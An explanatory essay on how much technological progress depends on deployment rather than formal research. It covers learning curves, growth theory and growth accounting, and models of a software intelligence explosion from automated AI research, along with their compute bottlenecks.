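# How much technological progress requires deployment rather than research laboratories

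## The question and the ideas it rests on

Technological progress has two broad sources, formal research and deployment. Formal research is organised research and development, in a laboratory or on a computer, that is funded as research. Deployment means producing a technology for customers and using it in real conditions, beyond prototypes and tests. Jovanovic (1995) writes that economists roughly credit invention to research and development and improvement to experience.

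Artificial intelligence could speed up these sources of progress by very different amounts. Software that does the work of scientists and engineers can run in many copies at once, but a factory still takes months or years to build, customers need years to find out how a product wears, and a clinical trial has to wait for patients to recover or fall ill. Suppose AI made research a hundred times faster while factories, customers and clinics kept their present pace. Technology would advance close to a hundred times faster if research drives all progress, but the speedup could be a small fraction of that if most progress comes from making and using things.

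Discussions of this problem often treat three separate questions as one. How much past progress came during production and use? Did that experience cause the progress or only accompany it? Could a better researcher have made the same progress without it?

The Boeing B-17, an American heavy bomber of the Second World War, shows how the amount of progress that happens during deployment can differ from the amount that deployment causes. Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences* studies the Seattle factory where Boeing built almost all of its B-17s. The first five aircraft of the mass-produced version, delivered in September 1941, took an average of 142,837 hours of direct labour per airframe. By August 1944 the figure had fallen to 15,316. Nearly nine-tenths of the labour was therefore eliminated after production began, but the cause is less clear. Monthly output rose over the same period from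 five aircraft to a peak of 362, and a bigger operation can save labour through finer specialisation even if nobody learns anything.

Even proof that production experience caused the fall in labour hours would not show that the experience was necessary. Better engineers might have worked out much of the final tooling and factory layout before the first airframe was built. *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses* (Colasuonno, 1967), a survey written at the US Air Force's technical institute, reports a Boeing study which found that intensive planning and tooling before production reduce the hours needed for the first unit. The later decline is then flatter because less remains to improve. A factory could evidently have learnt beforehand some of what it learns by producing, but we cannot tell from the B-17's labour records how much.

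### Wright's law

The usual way of measuring experience comes from aircraft making. Theodore Wright, director of engineering at the American manufacturer Curtiss-Wright, began studying how cost varies with quantity in 1922 and published his results in 1936 as "Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes". He plotted cost, and its components such as labour, against the number of aircraft built. On logarithmic scales the points lay close to a straight line, so each doubling of the number built cut the labour per aircraft by about the same percentage. Colasuonno adds that Wright found material and overhead costs falling too, and that he assumed no major design changes. Wright had little data by later standards. Mishina notes that one of his cases covered fewer than 150 aircraft and another fewer than 40. Later studies nevertheless found the same pattern in shipbuilding, machine tools, speciality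 chemicals and semiconductors.

In modern notation the experience curve, or Wright's law, is

c = c1 · Z^(−b)

Here Z is cumulative production, meaning all units made up to a given date; c is the cost of the latest unit; c1 is the cost of the first; and b sets how steeply cost falls. Doubling Z multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), whether the doubling runs from one unit to two or from a million to two million. The percentage saved at each doubling is the learning rate:

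learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

If the learning rate is 20%, then 2^(−b) = 0.8 and b = log(1.25) / log(2), or about 0.32. After ten doublings the factory has made 1,024 units, and the latest one costs 0.8^10, or about 11%, of what the first did. The tenth unit already costs less than half as much as the first, but later savings require far more production, since the first doubling takes one extra unit and the tenth takes 512.

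Engineers often name a learning curve by the percentage that remains after each doubling of output, so an "80% curve" has a learning rate of 20%. *Profit from the Learning Curve* (Hirschmann, 1964) gave an 80% curve for aircraft building, where assembly made up three-quarters of direct labour and machine work the rest. It gave an 85% curve when the two were equal and about a 90% curve when machine work made up three-quarters. Hirschmann's explanation was that people learn and machines mostly do not. For the B-17, Mishina's simplest regression gives b = 0.472, a learning rate of 27.9%, though he warns that the estimate is biased. These differences are modest after one doubling but large after ten.

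| Case | Learning rate | b | Cost after ten doublings, as a share of the first unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work mostly paced by machines | 10% | 0.15 | 35% |
| Assembly and machine work in equal parts | 15% | 0.23 | 20% |
| Typical aircraft building | 20% | 0.32 | 11% |
| B-17 labour, simplest regression | 27.9% | 0.47 | 4% |

Solar panels had a learning rate of 20% for more than four decades, according to Our World in Data's *Learning curves*, and their price fell from $106 to $0.38 per watt. At that rate, the fall corresponds to about 25 doublings of cumulative capacity, an increase of more than thirty million times. Most technologies do not behave this way, according to the same page, which gives bicycles, fridges and coal power plants as examples.

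Two differences in what studies measure affect how they compare. On Colasuonno's reading, Wright's curve described the average labour over all aircraft built so far, whereas J. R. Crawford, working with wartime data, applied the rule to each unit. Once production is well under way, both versions have the same learning rate, but at a rate of 20% the latest unit takes only about 68% of the average labour per unit so far. Labour is also only part of the cost. The price the US government paid for a B-17 fell by about 40%, far less than the labour hours did, because materials made up most of the total.

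If Wright's law is read as a statement of cause, it bears directly on the hundredfold question, because the number of units made is its only variable. Faster research would lower costs only if it increased production or changed c1 or b, and the formula doesn't show whether research can do either. But the law describes a regularity in data, which could have other causes. If cumulative production grows by 25% a year, it doubles about every three years, and a learning rate of 20% makes cost fall by about 7% a year. A technology whose cost fell by 7% a year for reasons unrelated to production would leave the same record. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) sets out this equivalence formally. It is one reason economists still dispute whether experience causes costs to fall.

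Thompson (2012) points out in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* that Wright avoided calling his result a learning curve, although military planners had been using the idea of learning by whole organisations for at least a decade. Some of the causes Wright listed involve learning, such as workers becoming more proficient, but others do not. For example, spreading the time spent setting up machines over more aircraft lowers the cost of each one even if every worker's skill stays the same.

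### Knowledge as a by-product, knowledge as a product

The American economist Kenneth Arrow turned this factory observation into a theory of economic growth in "The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing" (1962). Growth economists had recently concluded that the accumulation of machines alone could not explain the rise in output over two centuries, and that technological progress had to account for the rest. Their models assumed that technology improved over time but did not explain why. Geanakoplos recounts in *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics* that Arrow called such trends "a confession of ignorance" and complained that they gave policymakers nothing to act on.

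Arrow's alternative was learning by doing, the improvement that comes from producing something. He concluded from the psychology of learning that people learn by solving new problems and that repeating old ones teaches them little. He therefore measured experience by cumulative investment. Each new machine changes the conditions of work and presents new problems, so learning continues as long as investment does. He also drew on Wright's finding that the labour for the Nth airframe falls as N^(−1/3), a learning rate of about 21%. In Arrow's theory, knowledge is a by-product of making ordinary goods, and every firm can use it. A related idea, learning by using, covers improvement that comes from what users find out when they operate a product.

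Paul Romer, who shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics, put researchers in the place that Arrow had given to production. His theory, in the words of Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, places the search for new ideas by entrepreneurs and researchers "at the heart of economic growth". Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, starts from the observation that a design differs from a machine or a skill: once somebody has paid to create it, any number of people can use it at the same time at no further cost. The stock of designs, A, then grows according to

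new designs per year = δ · H_A · A

where H_A is the amount of skilled labour in research and δ is a constant for how productive that labour is. The stock A appears on the right-hand side because researchers build on earlier designs, so an engineer with the same schooling achieves more today than a century ago.

These theories imply opposite answers to the hundredfold question. In Romer's equation, multiplying research effort by a hundred makes the stock of designs grow a hundred times as fast. Arrow's theory has no research sector, so faster research changes nothing, and knowledge grows only as fast as investment. Each answer follows from what its author left out, so neither is evidence about the world. Romer acknowledged that leaving ordinary labour and capital out of the production of designs was an extreme simplification, and he wrote that endless growth in his model was "more like an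 assumption than a result". If each addition to the stock of designs helped later researchers by less than the one before, growth would slow.

Romer objected that Arrow's theory of learning by doing ties knowledge to investment in a fixed proportion that the theory does not explain, and that it rules out firms that invest in research on purpose. Yet he acknowledged that the equations of his own earlier model, from 1986, could describe either deliberate research or learning that comes with building machines. Two quite different accounts of where knowledge comes from can thus imply the same path for the whole economy, so economists cannot distinguish between them from a record of steady growth alone.

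Jovanovic's position lies between the two. Experience can raise the productivity of a given process, in some activities by several hundred percentage points, but the gains on any single process probably have a limit, so long-run growth depends on a supply of new inventions. On this view, a burst of research would open up many new processes, each at the costly start of its own experience curve. The answer to the hundredfold question then depends on how much experience a technology needs before it is worth much.

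### Three terms from growth economics

Economy-wide evidence on these theories comes mostly from growth accounting, which divides the growth of output among its sources. That growth has been large, and Romer noted in 1990 that an hour of work in the United States produced ten times as much value as it had a century earlier.

Capital deepening is growth in the machines, buildings and software available per hour worked. If a bakery buys a second oven and its bakers turn out more loaves per hour, capital deepening explains the gain, which requires no new knowledge of baking. Growth in total factor productivity is the output growth left over after counting growth in labour and capital. If the same bakers with the same ovens produce more because they found a better order for the day's batches, the gain counts as total factor productivity growth.

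Economists separate capital deepening from total factor productivity by weighting the growth of capital per hour by capital's share of income. Suppose output per hour rises by 6%, capital per hour rises by 9%, and owners of capital receive a third of income. Capital deepening then accounts for 3 percentage points of the growth in output per hour (a third of 9), and the remaining 3 points are growth in total factor productivity.

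That remainder includes learning by doing, better management, economies of scale and measurement errors as well as the results of research, so treating it as the contribution of research can overstate that contribution. It can also understate it, because research is partly responsible for capital deepening, since firms buy new machines because somebody has designed better ones. Romer makes this point when he describes technological change as the incentive for continued investment.

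The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1% and output stays the same. Butter and cooking oil have a high elasticity because a household can use oil when butter becomes more expensive. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero because extra left shoes alone do not make more pairs. Romer's industrial examples are trucks and trains, which are close substitutes, and computers and communications networks, which work best together.

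If the elasticity of substitution between two inputs is above 1, a large enough supply of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If it is below 1, adding more of the plentiful input raises output only towards a ceiling set by the scarce one. For research and deployment, the elasticity determines whether a hundredfold increase in research could make up for factories and clinics that have not sped up, or would soon be limited by them.

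### Three views

There are three main views on how far AI research could outrun deployment. The first is that AI systems that automate AI research will build ever better successors and soon surpass people in every field. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, describes this as almost the default story of AI progress but disputes it. The second, which Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue for in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, is that AI will add more to the economy by doing ordinary jobs throughout it than by doing research. The third is Reed's view that superhuman ability outside AI research will depend largely on deployment, because AI systems need real-world data to acquire it.

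## The case that automated research is enough

People who expect AI research to move faster than deployment argue that once AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, they could improve AI software at an accelerating pace without any new chips. They also argue that the improved systems could then do decades of research in fields such as biology in a few years.

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" made up of millions of copies of an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. He predicts that biology and medicine would then achieve in 5 to 10 years what human biologists would have achieved in 50 to 100, and calls this the "compressed 21st century". He is very sceptical that 100 years of progress could happen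 in one year.

His reasons concern formal research. He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. These discoveries are usually tools or techniques, such as genome sequencing, and he thinks a larger number of talented researchers could make them at least ten times as often. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck. Many could have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Most of these discoveries also do not depend on one another, so researchers could pursue many at once.

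This is decent evidence that discoveries could come faster, but we can learn little from it about how long a discovery takes to become a treatment. Amodei knows that cells and animals grow at a fixed speed and that trials on people often take years. He expects AI to work around such limits gradually, for instance by finding laboratory tests that replace animal experiments, and he calls his forecasts educated guesses.

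The narrower claim, about AI itself, has a more detailed literature. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, dates the steps. Its *Takeoff Forecast* starts from a "superhuman coder", a system that does the job of the best human coder in AI research, but faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies. The forecast estimates how long human researchers would take to get from each milestone to the next through software alone, with no increase in computing power for training. It then shortens that time according to an "AI R&D progress multiplier", which is how many times faster algorithms improve with AI's help than without it. With a multiplier of 10, a step that would take humans five years takes six months. In the scenario, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, the multiplier reaches 10 by the middle of the year and superintelligence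 follows by the end of it.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced the original model that December, has since moved the forecast for full automation of coding back by about three to five years. This is in significant part because the group now expects smaller speedups before coding is fully automated.

The automation of AI research has moved quickly. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. In March 2026, AI did 1% of Anthropic's research and development with people supervising only in broad terms, and by August it did 26%. The group, which includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, judges that productivity gains are still below the level that would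 set off an intelligence explosion but are likely approaching it.

### The feedback loop

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, describes how such an explosion would work. Training an AI model takes far more computing than running one copy of it, so the chips that trained a leading model can afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies. If the model can do everything an AI researcher does, those copies can work as a research staff.

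Chan and colleagues estimate how many automated researchers one company could run. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. In one set of research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on work that takes a person up to a day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, and the group gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems need no more computing power than today's. Eth and Davidson warn that the first expert-level systems might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's, in which case 10 million copies would do the work of a few thousand people.

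The automated staff then looks for better software, meaning everything about an AI system except the chips: its design, training method, data and surrounding tools. If the staff finds a way to run each AI researcher on half the computing power, the same chips can run twice as many researchers to look for the next improvement. But improvements get harder to find, because researchers pick the easy ones first. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is stronger.

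Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a single AI researcher who writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, and progress slows. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and each later doubling is quicker than the last. In this second case, the number of doublings grows without limit as the time since the start approaches eight months.

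### Why r above 1 means acceleration

A single number, the returns parameter r, captures the balance. Let A be the level of software, measured by how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can run, and let E be all the research effort spent so far. Eth and Davidson assume that

A is proportional to E^r

so each doubling of cumulative effort brings r doublings of software. For software to double once, cumulative effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), and every doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. The staff doing that work has meanwhile doubled in size. The time a doubling takes, as a multiple of the time the previous one took, is

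2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

When r = 1, each doubling of software takes as long as the last, so software grows at a steady exponential rate. When r is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last. In the example of the papers, r is about 0.63 if the work triples with each doubling and about 1.7 if it rises by half.

The table follows the formula through ten doublings, if the first takes 30 days.

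| Doubling of software | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| 2nd | 40 days | 30 days | 24 days |
| 3rd | 54 days | 30 days | 19 days |
| 5th | 98 days | 30 days | 12 days |
| 10th | 435 days | 30 days | 4 days |
| All ten together | 4.4 years | 10 months | 4.3 months |

With r = 1.5, the formula reaches infinity after about 145 days. Nobody expects this to happen, because r must fall towards zero as software nears the physical limits of the chips. It is unclear how far above human-level AI those limits lie. With r = 0.7, progress eventually fizzles, but the first five doublings still take less than ten months and make the software 32 times as efficient. Eth and Davidson very roughly compare this gain to a year of AI progress at today's pace from better software, better chips and higher spending combined, but starting from systems that can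 already automate AI research.

### What the data say about r

Researchers can estimate r today by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, because the same relation should hold when humans do the research. Eth and Davidson give a crude example for algorithms of all kinds. The median algorithm improved by 28% a year on large problems while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the US grew by about 7% a year, which gives an r of about 4.

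Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made more careful estimates, which Chan and colleagues use. Ho and Whitfill measured effort by the number of people publishing in a subfield of AI, and software by how much computing it takes to train a system to a given performance. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. For computer vision, the central estimate is about 1.3, with a 90% interval from 0.7 to 2.1. The interval for reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error, runs from 0.4 to 2.7. For language models, the central estimate is 1.9, and the interval, from 1.1 to 3.2, is the only one entirely above 1.

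To turn these estimates into a speed, Chan and colleagues use a standard equation from growth economics:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here E is the amount of research labour at a given moment, β measures how much harder ideas become to find as software improves, and λ measures how much is gained by adding researchers who work in parallel. After full automation E is proportional to A, so the growth rate of software is proportional to A^(λ−β). This rate rises over time if λ exceeds β, which is again the condition that r = λ/β exceeds 1. With Ho and Whitfill's average values, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times faster within about 17 months, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace then takes about five weeks.

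A λ of 1.40 is odd. Economists usually cap λ at 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. With λ set to 1 and r unchanged, the same calculation gives about 23 months.

The larger uncertainty is in r. The number of chips grew rapidly during the years the data cover, so some of the gains credited to researchers may have come from more computing power for experiments, which would make the estimates too high. But the estimates mostly leave out improvements that companies make to a model after its main training run. Counting authors in one subfield also misses ideas that come from other subfields. Eth and Davidson first raised their best guess to between 1 and 4 to allow for missing improvements, then cut it to between 0.5 and 2 because the number of chips would be fixed, so their adjusted range includes both outcomes.

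### Better researchers and shorter generations

Two papers from 2026 question the equation itself. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that the equation treats enough weak researchers as equal to one brilliant one. By that logic, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

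Tadepalli splits AI research into many tasks that complement one another. He distinguishes capability, the share of those tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work a chip does on them. If efficiency rises quickly but capability does not, the tasks that only humans can do limit overall progress. If capability rises alone, a fixed number of chips is spread over more and more tasks. An explosion therefore requires both to improve fast enough, and the slower one sets the long-run pace.

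For efficiency, he divides a growth rate of 0.92 a year by growth in research staff of 0.86 a year, both in logarithmic units, which gives an r of 1.07, barely above the threshold. For capability, he uses data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, on the longest tasks that AI completes half the time, measured by how long they take skilled humans. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only humans could do before, which leads to capability returns of 3.45. That figure is weaker than it looks because it assumes that 96 test tasks have the same mix of lengths as real AI research.

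Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, and 49% of the draws led to an explosion. He warns against reading this figure as a probability. The more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of draws, so the rate at which AI becomes cheaper to run is the most useful thing to measure.

Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the equation treats improvement as continuous, but an AI system has to finish building its successor before the successor can help. Ord calls the length of one trip around the loop the generation time. In the table above, the tenth doubling at r = 1.5 takes four days, but training a leading model can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues.

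Ord proves that growth can reach infinity in finite time only if the time each generation takes shrinks towards zero fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period. If every generation took three months, only four would fit into a year. Progress could still accelerate, since each generation might improve on the last by a larger factor, but it could not reach infinity in finite time.

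Eth and Davidson had anticipated part of this. If better algorithms make training 30 times as efficient, they suggest, developers could cut training time to a third and use the remaining factor of ten to train a larger model. Ord agrees that generation times could fall a long way but thinks it very unlikely that they could come arbitrarily close to zero. He finds it plausible that progress would accelerate while generation times shorten, then settle into a fast but steady exponential, and finally level off. His result limits how extreme an explosion could become, but still allows for a very large speedup before progress levels off.

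### The compute objection

AI research also depends on experiments. An idea for a better training method may seem promising but fail, and testing it takes computing power. With a fixed number of chips, a million new researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results.

Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, sets out the economic version of this objection before answering it. Let L be the amount of thinking that goes into research, K the computing power available for experiments, and Y the pace of software progress, all equal to 1 today. Then

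Y = (½ · K^ρ + ½ · L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The substitution exponent ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). If ρ is negative, the elasticity is below 1 and thinking is a poor substitute for experiments. In that case, if K stays at 1 while L grows without limit, the term L^ρ shrinks towards zero and the pace approaches a ceiling of (½)^(1/ρ). For ρ = −0.2 the ceiling is 2^5, or 32, so unlimited researchers of unlimited ability would make software progress at most 32 times as fast as today.

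| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Pace with 100 times as much thinking | Ceiling with unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 3.9 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 6.0 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 7.7 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | none |

Researchers at Epoch AI used this reasoning to argue against a software-only explosion. They took an estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital in US manufacturing, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and a ceiling of about 6. Because ideas also get harder to find, progress would slow down near the ceiling. Davidson reports that economists' estimates of ρ range from about −1.2 to −0.15, so nearly all of them imply a ceiling below 100.

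Davidson's main answer is that these numbers come from the wrong setting. In the studies behind them, the ratio of labour to capital typically changes by a factor of about two, whereas an explosion would change it by many factors of ten. The studies also cover short periods, and over longer ones firms reorganise so that their equipment limits them less. Fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise in days. The studies measure the effect of having more workers, while an explosion would also bring smarter and faster ones. When forecasters asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would go if every researcher at a company were as good as its best, the median answer was a factor of six.

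He also argues that a fixed supply of chips does not mean a fixed number of experiments, because software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic can reply that only experiments close in size to the largest models matter, and that more efficient software does not let a company run more of those. But over the past decade training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer of these experiments. If they were the bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed.

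A commenter on Davidson's essay went further and criticized the formula itself. It treats thinking and computing symmetrically, so a company with today's staff and a single abacus could have used it to conclude that modern chips would make its research only a few times faster. Any ceiling it gives depends on the two inputs being in balance today, which nobody has shown.

Davidson concludes that ρ probably lies between −0.2 and 0 and that computing power would matter little early in an explosion. By his own formula, the second conclusion understates the effect of computing power. With a thousand times as much thinking, the pace rises about 10 times if ρ is −0.2 and about 32 times if it is 0, already a threefold difference. He defines an explosion as effective training compute growing at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware, and puts the chance of one despite the bottleneck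 at 10% to 40%.

Estimates from other industries are only limited evidence about AI companies. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing power and staff inside AI companies, using 27 company-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how the ratio of computing power to staff changed as wages rose relative to the price of computing. The companies shifted strongly towards computing as it became relatively cheaper, which suggests that the two are good substitutes. The estimated elasticity is 2.58, well above 1.

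Whitfill and Wu then replaced computing power with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Computing power became much cheaper over the period, but those experiments became more expensive because the models grew so fast. The estimated elasticity dropped to −0.10. The elasticity can't be negative in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

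Neither figure is very reliable, because the companies do not publish how much computing they devote to research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this could badly distort the second estimate, because it nearly amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. The comparison still shows that the answer depends on whether researchers can learn from small experiments what will work in large models.

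The evidence is split on whether small experiments can stand in for large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power, as Eth and Davidson point out. But Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Tadepalli uses, retrained older language models with and without particular innovations and found that most of the gains depended on scale. They accounted for a 6,930-fold improvement in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which only about 2.6-fold did not depend on how much computing power the models used. Researchers limited to the chips available in 2012 might have found little of the rest. An automated workforce would start with today's far larger stock of chips, but it is unclear how many improvements remain to be found at that scale.

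The r needed for an explosion also depends on the elasticity. Whitfill and Wu show that if the elasticity is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to become easier to find as software improves, which they consider implausible. If it is above 1, r must exceed 1, the familiar condition. If it is exactly 1, the threshold depends on how much weight computing power has in research. If that weight is two-thirds, as Ho and Whitfill estimate for AI companies, r would have to exceed 3, and all of their central estimates of r are lower.

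On this evidence, a considerable speedup in AI software after full automation looks likely, since even a ρ of −0.4 gives a fourfold gain from a hundredfold increase in thinking. A self-sustaining explosion is much less certain, because it requires r to stay above 1 on a fixed stock of chips, and the published estimates come from years when the stock was growing fast.

### What the models leave out

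None of these models includes production experience as an input. In them, software improves with research labour, computing power and the existing level of software, regardless of how many people have used an AI product or what its makers learnt from them. If some past improvement came from use, the estimates of r attribute it to researchers.

Eth and Davidson mention experience curves only in an appendix. They note that the curves track cumulative production and that people usually attribute them to learning by doing, but they use them as indirect evidence that steady growth in some cumulative input brings steady improvement. They add that research spending on transistors and solar panels grew exponentially alongside production. They count this in favour of their equation, but it also means that these two cases cannot show whether research or production caused the improvement.

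For AI software the omission may be small, because a company can use an improved model for research almost as soon as it exists. Chan and colleagues chose to study software for this reason, since better hardware typically takes years of manufacturing and construction. They also suspect that, to advance in fields such as biology, AI may need real-world data that is slower and more expensive to collect. They say AI could speed up robotics, which could help automate chip production. But they add that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation all take time.

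Amodei is more optimistic about physical technology but agrees about the order of events. He expects other factors to heavily limit what intelligence can achieve at first, and AI to find ways around them over time. He calls how long that takes "the key question", and in his essay he answers it using his judgement about each field rather than a model.

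## The case that growth comes mainly from production and broad automation

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett think Amodei and other leaders of AI companies expect too much from automating research and too little from automating ordinary work. In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, they predict a "general automation explosion", in which AI takes over jobs such as selling goods or running office computer systems.

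Erdil and Barnett start by noting that the US spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour in research and development. An AI system that could do any job would therefore have far more paid work to do outside laboratories than inside them. Automating that work would make the economy much larger. They expect the larger economy to become more productive too, mostly through means other than formal research, such as learning by doing.

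### How a larger workforce could raise productivity

Economists compare inputs by their output elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when an input grows by 1%. Erdil and Barnett estimate that it is about 0.6 for labour in the US and about a fifth of that, or 0.12, for research. If both elasticities stayed constant, a hundred times as much labour would multiply output by about 16 (100^0.6), while a hundred times as much research would multiply it by about 1.7 (100^0.12).

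By these figures, labour in general has five times the effect of research but costs 20 times as much, so an extra dollar of research labour adds about four times as much output as an extra dollar of other labour. The true advantage is smaller because laboratory equipment accounts for part of the 0.12, but by this estimate the first AI workers would still add more output as researchers. Erdil and Barnett's conclusion fits a world with very many AI workers better. It also fits the incentives of private firms, which do not collect most of the benefits of their research.

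Automating labour could also change how economies grow. A country with a fixed number of human workers can keep building machines, but each new machine adds less than the last because there are fewer workers to run each one. If AI systems do the work, the country can build workers as well as machines, and doubling both doubles output. If a larger economy also finds better ways to produce, output more than doubles, which economists call increasing returns to scale.

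Suppose that a tenfold increase in machines and AI workers also doubles productivity. Output then rises 20-fold, and a country that reinvests a constant share of output grows twice as fast as before. Such increasing returns are one of three reasons Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) give for why AI could speed up growth about tenfold. The others are that an AI workforce could expand quickly and that output would jump if many tasks were automated within a short time. The paper considers nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and concludes that none decisively rules out such an acceleration.

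Increasing returns work the same way whether a larger economy becomes more productive by funding more research or by learning from production. Erdil and Barnett therefore need separate evidence that formal research plays a minor part, and they look for it in growth accounting.

### The accounts, line by line

US output per hour grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022, according to the figures Erdil and Barnett use. They attribute about half of this to capital deepening and 0.8 percentage points to total factor productivity growth. Most of the remainder is labour composition, the effect of a more educated and experienced workforce. The newest official table, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), has similar figures.

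| Percentage points a year | Erdil and Barnett, 1988–2022 | Bureau of Labor Statistics, 1987–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per hour | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Capital deepening | about half of the total | 0.9 |
| Part of it from firms' own research | no figure | 0.1 |
| Labour composition | no figure | 0.3 |
| Total factor productivity | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Part of it from private research | 0.2 | 0.2 |
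| Part of it from public research | 0.2 | no figure |

The official parts add up to 2.1 and not 2.0 because of rounding.

The 0.2 points for private research measures spillovers, the benefits that one firm's research brings to other firms. The Bureau of Labor Statistics explains the method in *Contribution of Research and Development (R&D) to Private Nonfarm Business Sector*. The bureau adds up what private firms have spent on research over the years, corrects for inflation and lets older research lose value with time. The contribution to growth is roughly the yearly increase in this stock of research, as a share of output, multiplied by its rate of return, which the bureau has assumed to be 30%. A contribution of 0.2 points means the stock grew each year by about 0.7% of output. If the true rate were 60%, the contribution would be 0.4 points.

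The figure for public research comes from a very different method. Studies of single government programmes are often careful, but Clancy, in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*, worries that they may not represent government research as a whole. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, looked at the whole country instead. They classified every significant change in the research budgets of five major federal agencies since the Second World War to identify those that were not responses to the state of the economy, then tracked innovation and productivity afterwards. Increases in non-defence research funding led to more innovation and, in the long run, higher business productivity.

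In the December 2023 version of their paper, Fieldhouse and Mertens estimated that government-funded research accounted for a quarter of postwar growth in business productivity. Erdil and Barnett apply that share to the 0.8 points of total factor productivity growth, which gives 0.2 points. Adding the 0.2 points from private research brings the total to 0.4 points, which is half of the growth in total factor productivity and about a fifth of the growth in output per hour. They attribute much of the rest to better management, learning by doing and the spread of knowledge between firms.

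### How much the one-fifth could move

By November 2024, Fieldhouse and Mertens had lowered their estimate of public research's share from a quarter to a fifth. This reduces its contribution from 0.2 points to 0.16, which barely changes the total.

A larger omission is the return that firms earn on their own research. The official accounts treat research as an asset, like a machine, so they count this return as part of capital deepening. It adds another 0.1 points a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics advises readers to count both this return and the spillovers to see the full effect of research.

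The omission also weakens a check that Erdil and Barnett make on their result. They note that US firms invest about $5 trillion a year in capital and $1 trillion in research, the same five-to-one ratio as the contributions of capital deepening and private research to growth. But the 0.2 points credited to private research are benefits to other firms, which a firm has little reason to consider when it sets its research budget, so the match may be a coincidence.

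Research also causes some of the capital deepening in the rest of the accounts, since better designs lead firms to buy more machines. Growth economists often write

Y = A · K^0.4 · L^0.6

where Y is output, A is total factor productivity, K is capital and L is labour. If capital and output grow at the same rate in the long run, output per hour grows at 1/0.6 times the rate of A. Each point of productivity growth then brings another two-thirds of a point through the extra machines, and research's 0.4 points become 0.67.

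This calculation attributes growth from the machines as well as the designs to research, but faster research would not bring the extra growth until somebody built and installed the machines. Raising research's share in this way therefore does not weaken the view that progress needs deployment.

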